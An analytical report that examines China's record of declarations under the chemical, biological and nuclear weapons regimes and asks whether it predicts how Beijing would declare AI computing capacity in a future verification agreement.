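# Does China's record of declaring civilian and withholding military activities predict how it would report AI computing capacity?

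## What a declaration is and what the prediction claims

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal report of its facilities, materials or activities to a treaty body or to other states. China has filed declarations under the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons regimes for decades. One reading of that record is that China reports its civilian, commercial and foreign-linked activities fairly fully and withholds military and historical ones. If that is right, the record might help predict how China would declare the amount and location of its computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, no agreement requires any two states to exchange such declarations, so every statement about what China would declare is a forecast.

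### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is a state's own claim, which outside inspectors can check. Suppose a government lists 40 chemical plants, with the products and tonnages of each. Inspectors can test the list's accuracy by visiting any of the 40, examining the equipment and logbooks, and comparing what they find with the form. These visits can't show that the list is complete, because inspectors don't know where to look for a plant that isn't on it. Finding one such plant would prove the list incomplete. Trade and purchase records can also help indirectly, because if the country imported more of a key ingredient than the 40 plants bought, the excess may have gone to an undeclared plant.

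The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which it checks that states do not divert nuclear material. Its legal remit already covered all the nuclear material of a state under full safeguards, declared or not. But according to an article in the IAEA's own Bulletin, the system it had built by the early 1990s had limited ability to check completeness, meaning whether a state had declared everything it should. Iraq's clandestine weapons programme exposed this weakness. The programme was discovered in 1991, and in 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that full safeguards should test completeness as well as correctness, the agency's word for accuracy (US Department of Energy, 2021). In a later report to the board, the IAEA (2013) called this both a right and an obligation, and tied it to assurances that nobody is diverting material from declared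 activities and that no undeclared activities exist.

The second assurance is still much harder to give. By 2024, 137 states under full safeguards had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could confirm this only for the declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An unfinished evaluation doesn't imply wrongdoing, but even with this wider access, the agency could conclude that nothing was missing from the declarations for little more than half of these states.

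### Three regimes and three strengths of promise

States' obligations to report vary in strength. A legally binding duty comes from a treaty in force, and a state that omits something the treaty covers has broken the law. A politically binding commitment is a promise that governments make to each other outside treaty law, usually at a conference. Under voluntary reporting, such as the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments send figures on their weapons transfers, the state decides whether to report and what to include.

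The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strictest of the three weapons regimes. It legally requires members to submit declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the declared sites. To check whether another member's declarations are complete, a member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities. These are Beijing's own figures. Even if they are accurate, the many routine inspections are evidence that China lets inspectors into the sites it declares, but only weak evidence that it declares everything.

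Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have made a political commitment to file confidence-building measures, which are annual forms on matters such as high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. A small UN support unit in Geneva collects the forms and makes them available to the other parties, but no standing body carries out inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on earlier work by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain part of the reason. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The rest of the explanation is political, as governments disagreed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and the talks on a verification protocol failed.

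States report their nuclear activities to the IAEA under rules that differ between states. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, instead has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it chooses which civilian facilities the agency may inspect. The agreement binds China once it has chosen. Because China is free to leave facilities off its list, the IAEA does not ask whether the list is complete in the same sense that it asks this of Japan or Morocco.

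These differences affect what can be inferred from an omission. Leaving a military site off a form that covers military sites is evidence of withholding, but leaving it off a voluntary list of civilian sites is evidence of very little.

### Why an AI agreement might count chips

Governments that wanted to limit or watch each other's AI would need something to measure. Models are a poor choice because even their developers cannot reliably verify many of their properties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, favours computing power, or "compute", as one of the most promising things to measure. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The hardware sits in large data centres that outsiders can spot. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone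 can copy, chips are physical objects that a government can count or deny to others. Few companies can build at this scale, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute is an imperfect measure of what governments care about, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Daley adds that models can also gain abilities by doing more computation while answering, without a new training run that a monitor could notice. Daley still defends verifying training compute in the near term, arguing that a large run is a visible industrial event that leaves evidence before the model is finished.

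A training cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips in one building with fast connections can train a large model together, while the same number scattered over a hundred towns would struggle to. A PFLOPS is a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) arithmetic operations a second. China reports its computing capacity in this unit, usually for numbers held at 16-bit precision (FP16). Capacity can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. The H100 is a widely used AI processor from 2022. Nvidia rates it at just under 1 PFLOPS in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 PFLOPS is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion is wrong if the original figure refers to another precision, since most chips run faster at lower precision. It also doesn't show whether the chips are linked.

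Capacity is a stock, and a training run is something a developer does with it. The total number of operations in a run is roughly

chips × operations per second per chip × share of the time in useful work × seconds.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed (an assumed but ordinary figure) would perform 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A declaration of capacity therefore shows the upper limit on the runs a country could carry out, but not which ones it did.

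Proposals differ on whether states should report training runs or computing capacity. Daley considers a hypothetical US–China agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a set size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. The board also lists measures of capacity that outsiders could verify: the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computing power. Either way, someone would have to know which clusters exist, because anyone trying to cheat would use an unlisted one.

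The board insists that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Yet it expects tamper-resistant checks built into the chips to take years, and says a step-by-step approach would have to begin with other techniques, including cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting. The early years of any agreement might therefore depend heavily on what each state chose to report, which is why China's reporting habits matter.

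### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

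The current round began in September 2026. On September 20, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips, the subject closest to counting computing capacity. Xi made a state visit to Washington within days. Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists the results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They include an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches Xinhua's list almost word for word, except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence".

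In November the leaders met again, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover the alert channel and methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On the eve of the summit, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent then announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve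 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

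None of this is a plan to exchange data on computing capacity, and there is no public sign that either Washington or Beijing has proposed one. The incident channel comes closest, since the two governments would use it to report to each other. But they would send alerts after incidents, without providing an inventory that the other side could check for gaps.

### The prediction in two parts

The first part of the prediction is that China would declare in full the capacity in its national computing power network, the state programme to connect, monitor and schedule computing centres across the country. This part would be wrong if Beijing left out centres that Chinese officials or operators had already described as connected, or gave a single national total where the agreement asked for a list of facilities. A warning could come before any agreement is signed, if officials stopped publishing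 figures they now publish. An inflated number for a listed centre would not count against this part, because it predicts only that the declaration would be complete, not that its figures would be accurate.

The second part of the prediction is that China would withhold military and strategically sensitive training clusters. A declaration that listed a large People's Liberation Army cluster, with its location and capacity, would be strong evidence against this. So would full entries for the clusters on which the leading Chinese laboratories train their best models, provided that Beijing treated those as sensitive. That condition is a weakness, because if any missing cluster can be called "sensitive" afterward, the prediction can't be proved wrong. A fair test has to define the category beforehand, by who owns the cluster, who uses it and what they train on it.

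Confirming the second part is harder than refuting it. If China declared no military cluster, it could be hiding one or could have none, and only outside evidence that a cluster exists would show that it was hiding one. If the agreement exempted military facilities, China could also leave them out and still comply fully. Testing the prediction would then mean examining the negotiations to see whether Beijing had insisted on the exemption or merely accepted one that Washington wanted too.

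Some clusters fall under both parts of the prediction. Daley points out that the same installation may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If a centre belongs to the national network and also rents time to a defence institute, China would declare it according to the first part and omit it according to the second. Chemical plants and biological laboratories pose the same difficulty, and China has had to decide what to declare about them.

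## Chemical and biological weapons: an admitted programme and a disputed one

China admits that it once had a chemical weapons programme and denies that it ever had a biological one. If it withheld everything military or historical, it would have kept quiet about both. This is the closest thing in China's record to a controlled comparison, because the same government was reporting on similar work under two very different sets of rules.

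### What the chemical convention makes a state declare

China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on April 29, 1997. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011), prepared for the Senate on chemical compliance, lists what each member's initial declaration must cover. A government must report any chemical weapons it holds, any plant for producing them that it has had since January 1, 1946, and any laboratory or test site it has used since then mainly to develop them. It must also report old or abandoned chemical weapons on its territory, chemicals it keeps for riot control, and any chemical weapons or production equipment it has sent to or received from other countries since 1946. A state must therefore declare a weapons plant that closed in 1960, even if it dismantled its whole programme before joining.

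Members then report each year on chemical work that remains legal. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the rule that each member "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". The relevant chemicals are mainly those on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 consists mostly of nerve and blister agents and their close precursors, which have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses. Industry uses thousands of tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, to make products including plastics and pesticides. States must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making something more dangerous.

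Armies need small quantities of Schedule 1 agents to test gas masks and detectors properly. The convention caps each country's total at one tonne. An army can make its supply in a "single small-scale facility", and one more facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Governments must declare both facilities, and OPCW inspectors visit them. Members must also report each year on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons. A military laboratory may therefore legally make nerve agent for defensive research, but only if its government declares the laboratory.

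Locations and quantities are easier to declare than purpose, but the State Department's 2011 report treats purpose as the test of whether research is legal. Research on protection is allowed at a suitable scale, while research meant to improve a weapon breaks the convention even if the researchers never handle a chemical agent.

### A long list of factories, with at least one missing

China declares more chemical plants than any other country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview* quotes China's own count of 1,855 declared industrial facilities in 2008, about a third of the world total. For 2022, China declared 1,450 plant sites, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023).

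The fall looks odd because China's chemical industry grew enormously over the same period. A change of unit may explain part of it, since one site can contain several facilities. But China's official report on carrying out the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, also counted facilities and had already put the total at 1,425 for 2014. Of these, 38 handled Schedule 2 chemicals, 176 handled Schedule 3 chemicals and 1,211 made unlisted chemicals. Mergers and the closure of small plants could also have shortened the list. The totals alone can't show whether the list included every plant it should have.

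Compiling the list takes a sizeable bureaucracy. Companies enter their data online, and officials at several levels of government manage the filings. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the system day to day. The ministry also gathers figures on computing capacity. Seventeen government departments meet to settle larger questions.

The OPCW had carried out 710 inspections of all types in China by March 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A year later, Shen (2026) reported more than 540 industry inspections in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* and said they had left no issue outstanding. The number of industry inspections was 475 in April 2023, so China has received about 22 a year since then. At that rate, with about 1,390 sites open to inspection, the average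 site would be inspected about once every 60 years.

The OPCW doesn't spread its inspections evenly, though. In 2022, when the pandemic sharply reduced the number of inspections, 14 of the 15 in China were at plants in the small Schedule 2 group. This focus is sensible, but it means inspectors rarely see most of the plants China has declared, let alone any it didn't declare.

At least one factory does seem to have been missing from China's declarations. By 2010 US officials had learned that a Chinese drug factory had spilled nitrogen mustard, a blister agent on Schedule 1. The factory apparently made the agent as an intermediate, a substance that one step of a process produces and a later step uses up. OPCW members had agreed in 2005 that making such an intermediate counts as production if it lasts long enough to be separated out. In its 2011 report, the State Department found that China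 had not declared the factory and might have been required to declare it, and perhaps others like it.

The department did not allege that the factory was connected to weapons. The company may not have known the rule, or the ministry may not have known about the company, and either would explain the omission as well as concealment would. Denmark discovered in 2010 that one of its own drug makers had been producing the same chemical, and reported itself. The Chinese case is still a counterexample to the idea that Beijing declares all its civilian activities. A country with thousands of computing centres might similarly leave some off a declaration without anyone deciding to hide them.

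### The weapons plants and the army's laboratory

In September 1993, eight months after China signed the convention, its Foreign Ministry issued a statement about the Yinhe, a Chinese freighter that the United States suspected of carrying weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors had searched the ship and found none. The ministry added that China had publicly committed itself "not to produce or possess chemical weapons". The statement, which appears in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012), did not address what China had done in earlier decades.

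In its initial declaration to the OPCW, China disclosed small-scale plants for producing chemical warfare agents, which it has since destroyed under verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* describes the admitted programme as small and offensive. Both organisations date the admission to 1997. The State Department dates the initial declarations to 1998, which would make China several months late, since original members had 30 days to submit them.

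The admission led to further duties. Under the rules on the OPCW's website, a state that destroys a former weapons plant must file an annual plan that gives the plant's name and location, the buildings and equipment it will destroy, and the method it will use. Afterwards it must report what it did. Fourteen states have declared 97 such plants, according to the OPCW (2025). By the end of 2023, its director-general had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted uses.

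Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons themselves, and China is not among the seven that the OPCW names. The eighth, which asked the OPCW to protect its identity, is widely understood to be South Korea. China's position therefore seems to be that it once made chemical agents but had none left by the time it joined the convention. Inspectors can confirm that a plant is gone, but confirming how much it made and where the product went is much harder, because they would have to rely on decades-old records kept by the state they were inspecting.

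The public knows very little about China's former weapons plants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives neither their number nor their locations, and Beijing's inspection totals don't show them either. The Foreign Ministry's 2023 report lists 621 inspections, 475 under the article on industry and other permitted work and 146 concerning Japanese weapons. Those two categories account for the whole total, so no inspections are listed separately for the former Chinese plants. The ministry may have left them out or counted them under another heading. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a country's declaration to a treaty body even when the declaration is detailed, and the same could be true of a declaration of AI clusters.

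China also declares two working military facilities every year. Both belong to the Institute of Chemical Defence, an army research institute in Beijing. According to China's 2015 implementation report, the government told the OPCW in March 2015 what the institute had produced the year before at its small-scale facility and its 10-kilogram laboratory. In September it declared the Schedule 1 chemicals that the two expected to make in 2016. OPCW staff made a technical visit to the small-scale facility in June 2019. China received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, probably at one of these two sites. It has declared its national protection programme every year since 2002, although the convention had been in force since 1997.

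These declarations are hard to reconcile with a general habit of withholding military activity. Every year, China named an army institute and described its work with some of the deadliest chemicals on the schedules. Its declaration of former weapons plants is stronger evidence, because the plants were both military and historical.

But Beijing probably gave up little by declaring any of this. The convention permits the laboratory, and its output is tiny. The institute was already unusually open for a military body. The OPCW designated its analytical laboratory in 1998 to help test samples from inspections, and foreign officials have attended protection courses there. If China's declaration was true, it had also already abandoned the weapons programme it admitted to. These declarations therefore don't show that Beijing would be as open about a military asset that it was still building up and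 that gave it an advantage.

Unlike in the other cases, China gains from declaring the chemical weapons that Japanese troops left there at the end of the Second World War. By the end of 2024 it had declared 153,677 items, and Japan had destroyed most of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes Japan pay for this work, so every new find adds to Japan's costs. It also supports the State Council Information Office's lengthy complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines.

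### How Washington changed its mind

For more than a decade, the US government did not believe China's chemical weapons declaration. In March 1999 the Pentagon told Congress that China was thought to have an advanced chemical warfare programme that could produce agents and load them into weapons, and an inventory covering the full range of traditional agents. The State Department's compliance report for 2001, published in June 2003, alleged that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile.

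In its milder 2005 report, the department held that China could still mobilise production, but that there was too little information to tell whether it had an active offensive research programme. By 2010 its remaining doubts were mostly about past activities. It could not confirm that China had fully declared what it had produced, what had happened to the agents and whether it had given any to another country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes all three findings.

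In August 2011, the State Department concluded that China had accurately declared its historical programme, including production and what happened to the agents. The department's general compliance report of March 2012 listed no chemical weapons issues involving China.

The 2011 report does not explain why the department dropped the accusation. It mentions a dialogue with Beijing since 1998, in which China may have supplied explanations or corrections. US intelligence may also have been wrong from the start, as it was about the Yinhe. Either way, the department alleged far more in 2003 than it was willing to assert eight years later. The 2011 finding is weakened because it also rests on evidence that the department has not published, but it is somewhat more credible because Washington had little reason to do Beijing a favour by dropping the accusation.

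The U.S. State Department noted in 2011 that China had given no information on possible transfers of chemical agents to another country, and thought China was unlikely to provide any. The convention requires states to declare such transfers. If China made any, its declaration was incomplete, which would count against the view that Beijing is open about activities with a foreign link. Beijing may instead be open about what other countries did in China, as with the Japanese weapons, and less open about its own conduct abroad. However, a single unproven case is weak evidence for this.

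A new dispute began in 2021, when the State Department first reported that it could not certify China's compliance. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that the department made the stronger finding of non-compliance only for Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), which covers 2023, gives the reasons. Scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs such as fentanyl that can incapacitate or kill when sprayed into the air. Other Chinese organisations had been conducting or directing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. US diplomats raised the possible development of aerosolised fentanyl with their Chinese counterparts in November 2023,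 and China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement.

That reply did not cover military research. China had also opposed a 2021 decision by OPCW members that spraying such drugs does not count as legitimate law enforcement. It argued in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that the convention lets each state choose its policing methods, provided the types and quantities of chemicals suit the purpose. The United States raised its concerns again at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024.

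None of this shows that China left anything out of its declarations. Fentanyl is not on any of the convention's three schedules, so a laboratory that studies it does not have to report that work in the annual declaration for scheduled chemicals. The dispute is over the purpose of the research. The United States could, in principle, request a challenge inspection of the military institute, but the State Department prefers to try diplomacy first. According to the OPCW, no member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

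### Annual forms that nobody inspects

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. Members have exchanged confidence-building forms since 1987, and they expanded the forms in 1991 and simplified them in 2011.

The forms cover high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants, national biodefence programmes and their facilities, unusual disease outbreaks, and relevant laws. On one form, governments are asked whether their country has had an offensive or defensive biological programme at any time since January 1, 1946. A government that answers yes should give the dates and summarise the work, stating whether it included production, testing, weaponisation or stockpiling, and what happened to the agents afterwards. The period is the same as in the chemical convention, and the questions are similar.

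A false answer has quite different consequences here, because no inspector will check it. Other governments can read the forms and ask questions, but the state that filed them has no legal duty to satisfy anyone. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that this lack of verification weakens both deterrence and detection. Disclosure of past programmes is only a political commitment, so an omission does not by itself break the law, although the Washington Times (2022) described disclosure as a requirement of the treaty.

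China has filed every year since 1989, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). About 40% of the convention's 186 members filed nothing in 2024, even after several years of improvement. But Washington accuses China of leaving things out of its filings.

### The biological programme that China denies

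The US government assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. According to the 2025 compliance report, historical information suggests that production took place at two facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, Henan province. China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. China has never identified either facility or disclosed any offensive programme in its declaration forms.

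Beijing denies all of it. Its long-standing position is that it has never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons.

The significance of China's silence depends on when the programme ended. If it ended before China joined the convention in 1984, the silence would be a failure to keep a political commitment. If it ran to the late 1980s, China would also have been violating a treaty it had recently joined, and filling in the form truthfully would mean admitting that. The State Department's published dates have shifted somewhat. In 2022 it reported that the offensive work continued until 1987, according to The Washington Times, while its 2025 report gives "at least the late 1980s".

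The 2025 edition also states that the production at Beijing and Lingbao took place "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972". It was Taiwan that signed in 1972, under the name Republic of China. The People's Republic joined in 1984, as the same page correctly records. The wording may just be careless, but it leaves unclear whether the department thinks that production stopped by 1972 or continued until about 1984.

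The department's formal conclusion is more cautious than its account of the history. It uses the word "violation" only when it has reached a determination, and "concerns" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It describes Russia and North Korea as in violation, and expresses concerns about China. It finds only that it lacks the information to determine whether China has eliminated its old programme, as the convention requires.

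Hardly any of the evidence is public. The unclassified report gives no documents, witnesses or photographs for the two facilities, and its list of agents is qualified with "reportedly". The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence for its charges. The classified annexes may contain better evidence. But the State Department, also relying on secret intelligence, once accused China of running an active chemical weapons programme and then largely withdrew the charge, which is a good reason not to treat the biological accusation as established.

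Washington dropped most of its chemical weapons accusation after about a decade, but it still questions China's compliance on biological weapons, as it has since 1993. The biological evidence may be better, or there may simply have been nothing to settle the question. In the chemical case, China had filed a detailed declaration, foreign inspectors had checked the destruction of its plants, and US and Chinese officials had a text to argue over. In the biological case, China has given no account of a programme to compare with the intelligence, and no inspector has a right to visit Lingbao.

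The two governments have not made much use of direct talks either. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials did not appear for a 2020 video meeting on biological weapons compliance, citing technical problems. It was the first time in four years that they had not met the Americans on the subject, and they declined again the following year. China may have had something to hide, or it may not have wanted to discuss germ weapons with Washington during the Covid-19 pandemic.

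China probably had some kind of offensive biological weapons programme. The US government has said so for more than three decades and names two locations. China ran a chemical weapons programme during the Cold War, and several other major powers have pursued biological weapons. It is much less certain how large the programme was, whether it continued after 1984 and what happened to its stocks. If the programme existed, China withheld from its biological weapons forms the same kind of information that it gave the OPCW about its chemical weapons.

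### Marine toxins and military laboratories

The United States also objects to China's omission of current research on marine toxins from its forms. The State Department first raised this work in its April 2024 annual report, according to The Washington Times (2024). The U.S. State Department raised it again in 2025, reporting that Chinese institutions were identifying, testing and characterising diverse families of potent toxins, and that Chinese organisations were conducting and directing military research in this field.

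This complaint is easier to check than the one about the Cold War, since researchers publish papers and institutes have websites. The omission is harder to interpret, because the forms ask about biodefence programmes and each government decides which research belongs to one. Drug companies are also interested in sea creatures' venoms, and the painkiller ziconotide, already in use, copies a cone snail toxin. A Chinese official could therefore call a toxin project marine biology or medical research and leave it off the form in good faith. That explanation is less convincing if the army paid for the project or a military medical institute carried it out, and the State Department cites military medical institutions among those doing toxin research in 2024.

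The American complaints cover the two old production sites and the toxin work, not every military laboratory. By contrast, the department says that Russia has never declared any of its defence ministry's sites in its forms. The department would presumably have said the same of China if it were true, which suggests that China does list some military biodefence laboratories, though a missing accusation is weak evidence. Each government also decides whether to make its forms public, so much of what outsiders know about China's forms comes from its accuser, the United States.

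Toxins also fall under the chemical convention. Saxitoxin, a poison that certain marine algae produce and that builds up in shellfish, is on Schedule 1 alongside sarin. If a Chinese army laboratory makes it for protective purposes, Beijing has to declare the facility to the OPCW, which can inspect it. But tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, and most other marine toxins are not on any schedule. Even for saxitoxin, a state need not declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other non-military research. China could therefore leave much of the work that worries Washington out of both sets of declarations without breaking a binding rule on what it must declare.

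## Nuclear facilities: what China opens to inspectors and what it keeps out

China decides which of its nuclear facilities to declare for safeguards, whereas the chemical convention asks every member the same questions and every government receives the same biological forms. China was slow to declare any. By 1985 the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had opened some of their civilian plants to the IAEA. That September a Chinese delegate, Zhou Ping, surprised the agency's annual conference by offering "some of its civilian nuclear installations" for safeguards "at an appropriate time", but he didn't say which ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. No treaty required the offer, since China had joined the agency only the year before and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Western diplomats thought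 Beijing wanted other countries to have more confidence in its growing civilian programme.

### How the voluntary offer works

China and the IAEA signed their voluntary offer agreement on September 20, 1988, and it took effect a year later. Under Article 1 of the official French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China gives the agency a list of peaceful nuclear facilities and may add or remove facilities if it sees fit. Under Article 2, the IAEA picks facilities from the list from time to time and notifies China of its choice. Safeguards apply only to the nuclear material in the facilities the IAEA has chosen. China must keep accounts of that material, send the agency reports and design information, and admit inspectors, who take their own measurements.

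Article 12 lets China withdraw material from safeguards by notifying the IAEA. The article doesn't require China to give a reason or obtain the agency's consent.

Suppose China has reported 100 tonnes of uranium at a selected fuel factory and inspectors find 95. China would have to explain the difference, and if it couldn't, the case might go to the IAEA's board. But if China had notified the agency that it was withdrawing five tonnes, the accounts would balance and the inspectors would have no right to follow the uranium. In Japan, which is under full safeguards, inspectors could still account for the same five tonnes wherever they went in the country, because the uranium would remain under safeguards. The preamble to China's agreement acknowledges that its aim necessarily differs from that of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons.

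Some of China's other protections are similar to those of states under full safeguards. China can object to particular inspectors, and it can have inspectors study its most sensitive design documents in China instead of sending copies to the agency. But states under full safeguards are bound to their agreements for as long as they stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while China can end its agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the agency, it thinks the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

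The IAEA words its yearly findings to fit these rules. NEI Magazine reported that, for 2024, the agency concluded that safeguarded material in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow. That conclusion would be true even if China had moved uranium from a selected plant into its weapons programme, as long as it had given notice.

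For 2019, the IAEA also reported no withdrawals of nuclear material from the selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* shows that the agency did not say the same of China. China therefore probably withdrew some material that year. It may only have gone to another civilian plant that the IAEA hadn't selected, but the public record doesn't show where it went.

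### Thirty facilities offered and two selected

China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include pressurised water reactors (the most common type for generating power), research reactors, one heavy water reactor and one high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. China has also offered one uranium enrichment plant and one nuclear fuel production line. The ministry doesn't name the facilities or say how many contain foreign equipment.

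Being on the list usually has no practical consequence. In its annual report for 2023, the IAEA named two Chinese facilities under safeguards: the HTR-PM high-temperature reactor at Rongcheng in Shandong and the enrichment plant in Shaanxi. A research reactor on the 2019 list was no longer included. Japan had 126 facilities under safeguards in 2023.

The IAEA, not Beijing, is responsible for the gap between 30 and two, because the agency selects the facilities. It selected only ten that year across all five nuclear-weapon states. Its budget is limited, and it learns little from inspecting a power station in a country that already has nuclear weapons and may keep other reactors off the list. Under the 1988 agreement, the agency should also spend no more on China than the agreement's purpose requires.

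The IAEA may also pick a facility for what it can learn there. The HTR-PM's fuel comes in hundreds of thousands of graphite balls that move through the core, and they are harder to count than ordinary fuel rods. China and the agency worked out together how to safeguard the reactor, and the ministry presents this as a contribution to the agency's skills.

One of the two selected facilities, the Shaanxi plant, depended on Russia for its first centrifuges in the 1990s. The other, the HTR-PM, is a Chinese design. Two facilities are far too few to show whether China is more open about foreign-linked activities.

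The facilities missing from China's list are more informative. China runs three civilian centrifuge enrichment plants, at Hanzhong in Shaanxi, Lanzhou, and Emeishan in Sichuan, according to *Countries* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The panel is a group of independent experts who track the materials used in nuclear weapons. The ministry mentions only one enrichment plant among the 30 facilities, and the IAEA's list shows it is the one in Shaanxi. The other two belong to Plant 504 and Plant 814, the complexes where China once enriched uranium for bombs. An older plant at one of them is still operating.

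China did not offer these two plants for inspection, although they make fuel for civilian reactors, and it has not explained why. It may have worried that inspectors would see something of the neighbouring military work, or it may have seen no benefit in offering a second and third plant of the same kind.

### How an import contract can put a facility on the list

Some facilities are on the safeguards list because a foreign supplier asked for it. In *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*, Wang and Xu, lawyers at the Zhong Lun firm in Beijing, describe the procedure for Chinese companies that import nuclear equipment. The supplier makes the request, usually because its government's nuclear cooperation agreement with China provides for one. The Chinese company that will use the equipment and the authority above it must both consent, and the State Administration for Science,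 Technology and Industry for National Defence must then approve. Finally, China's atomic energy agency undertakes in writing to put the facility on the list. In the contract, the buyer agrees to use the goods only in a listed facility and only for peaceful purposes.

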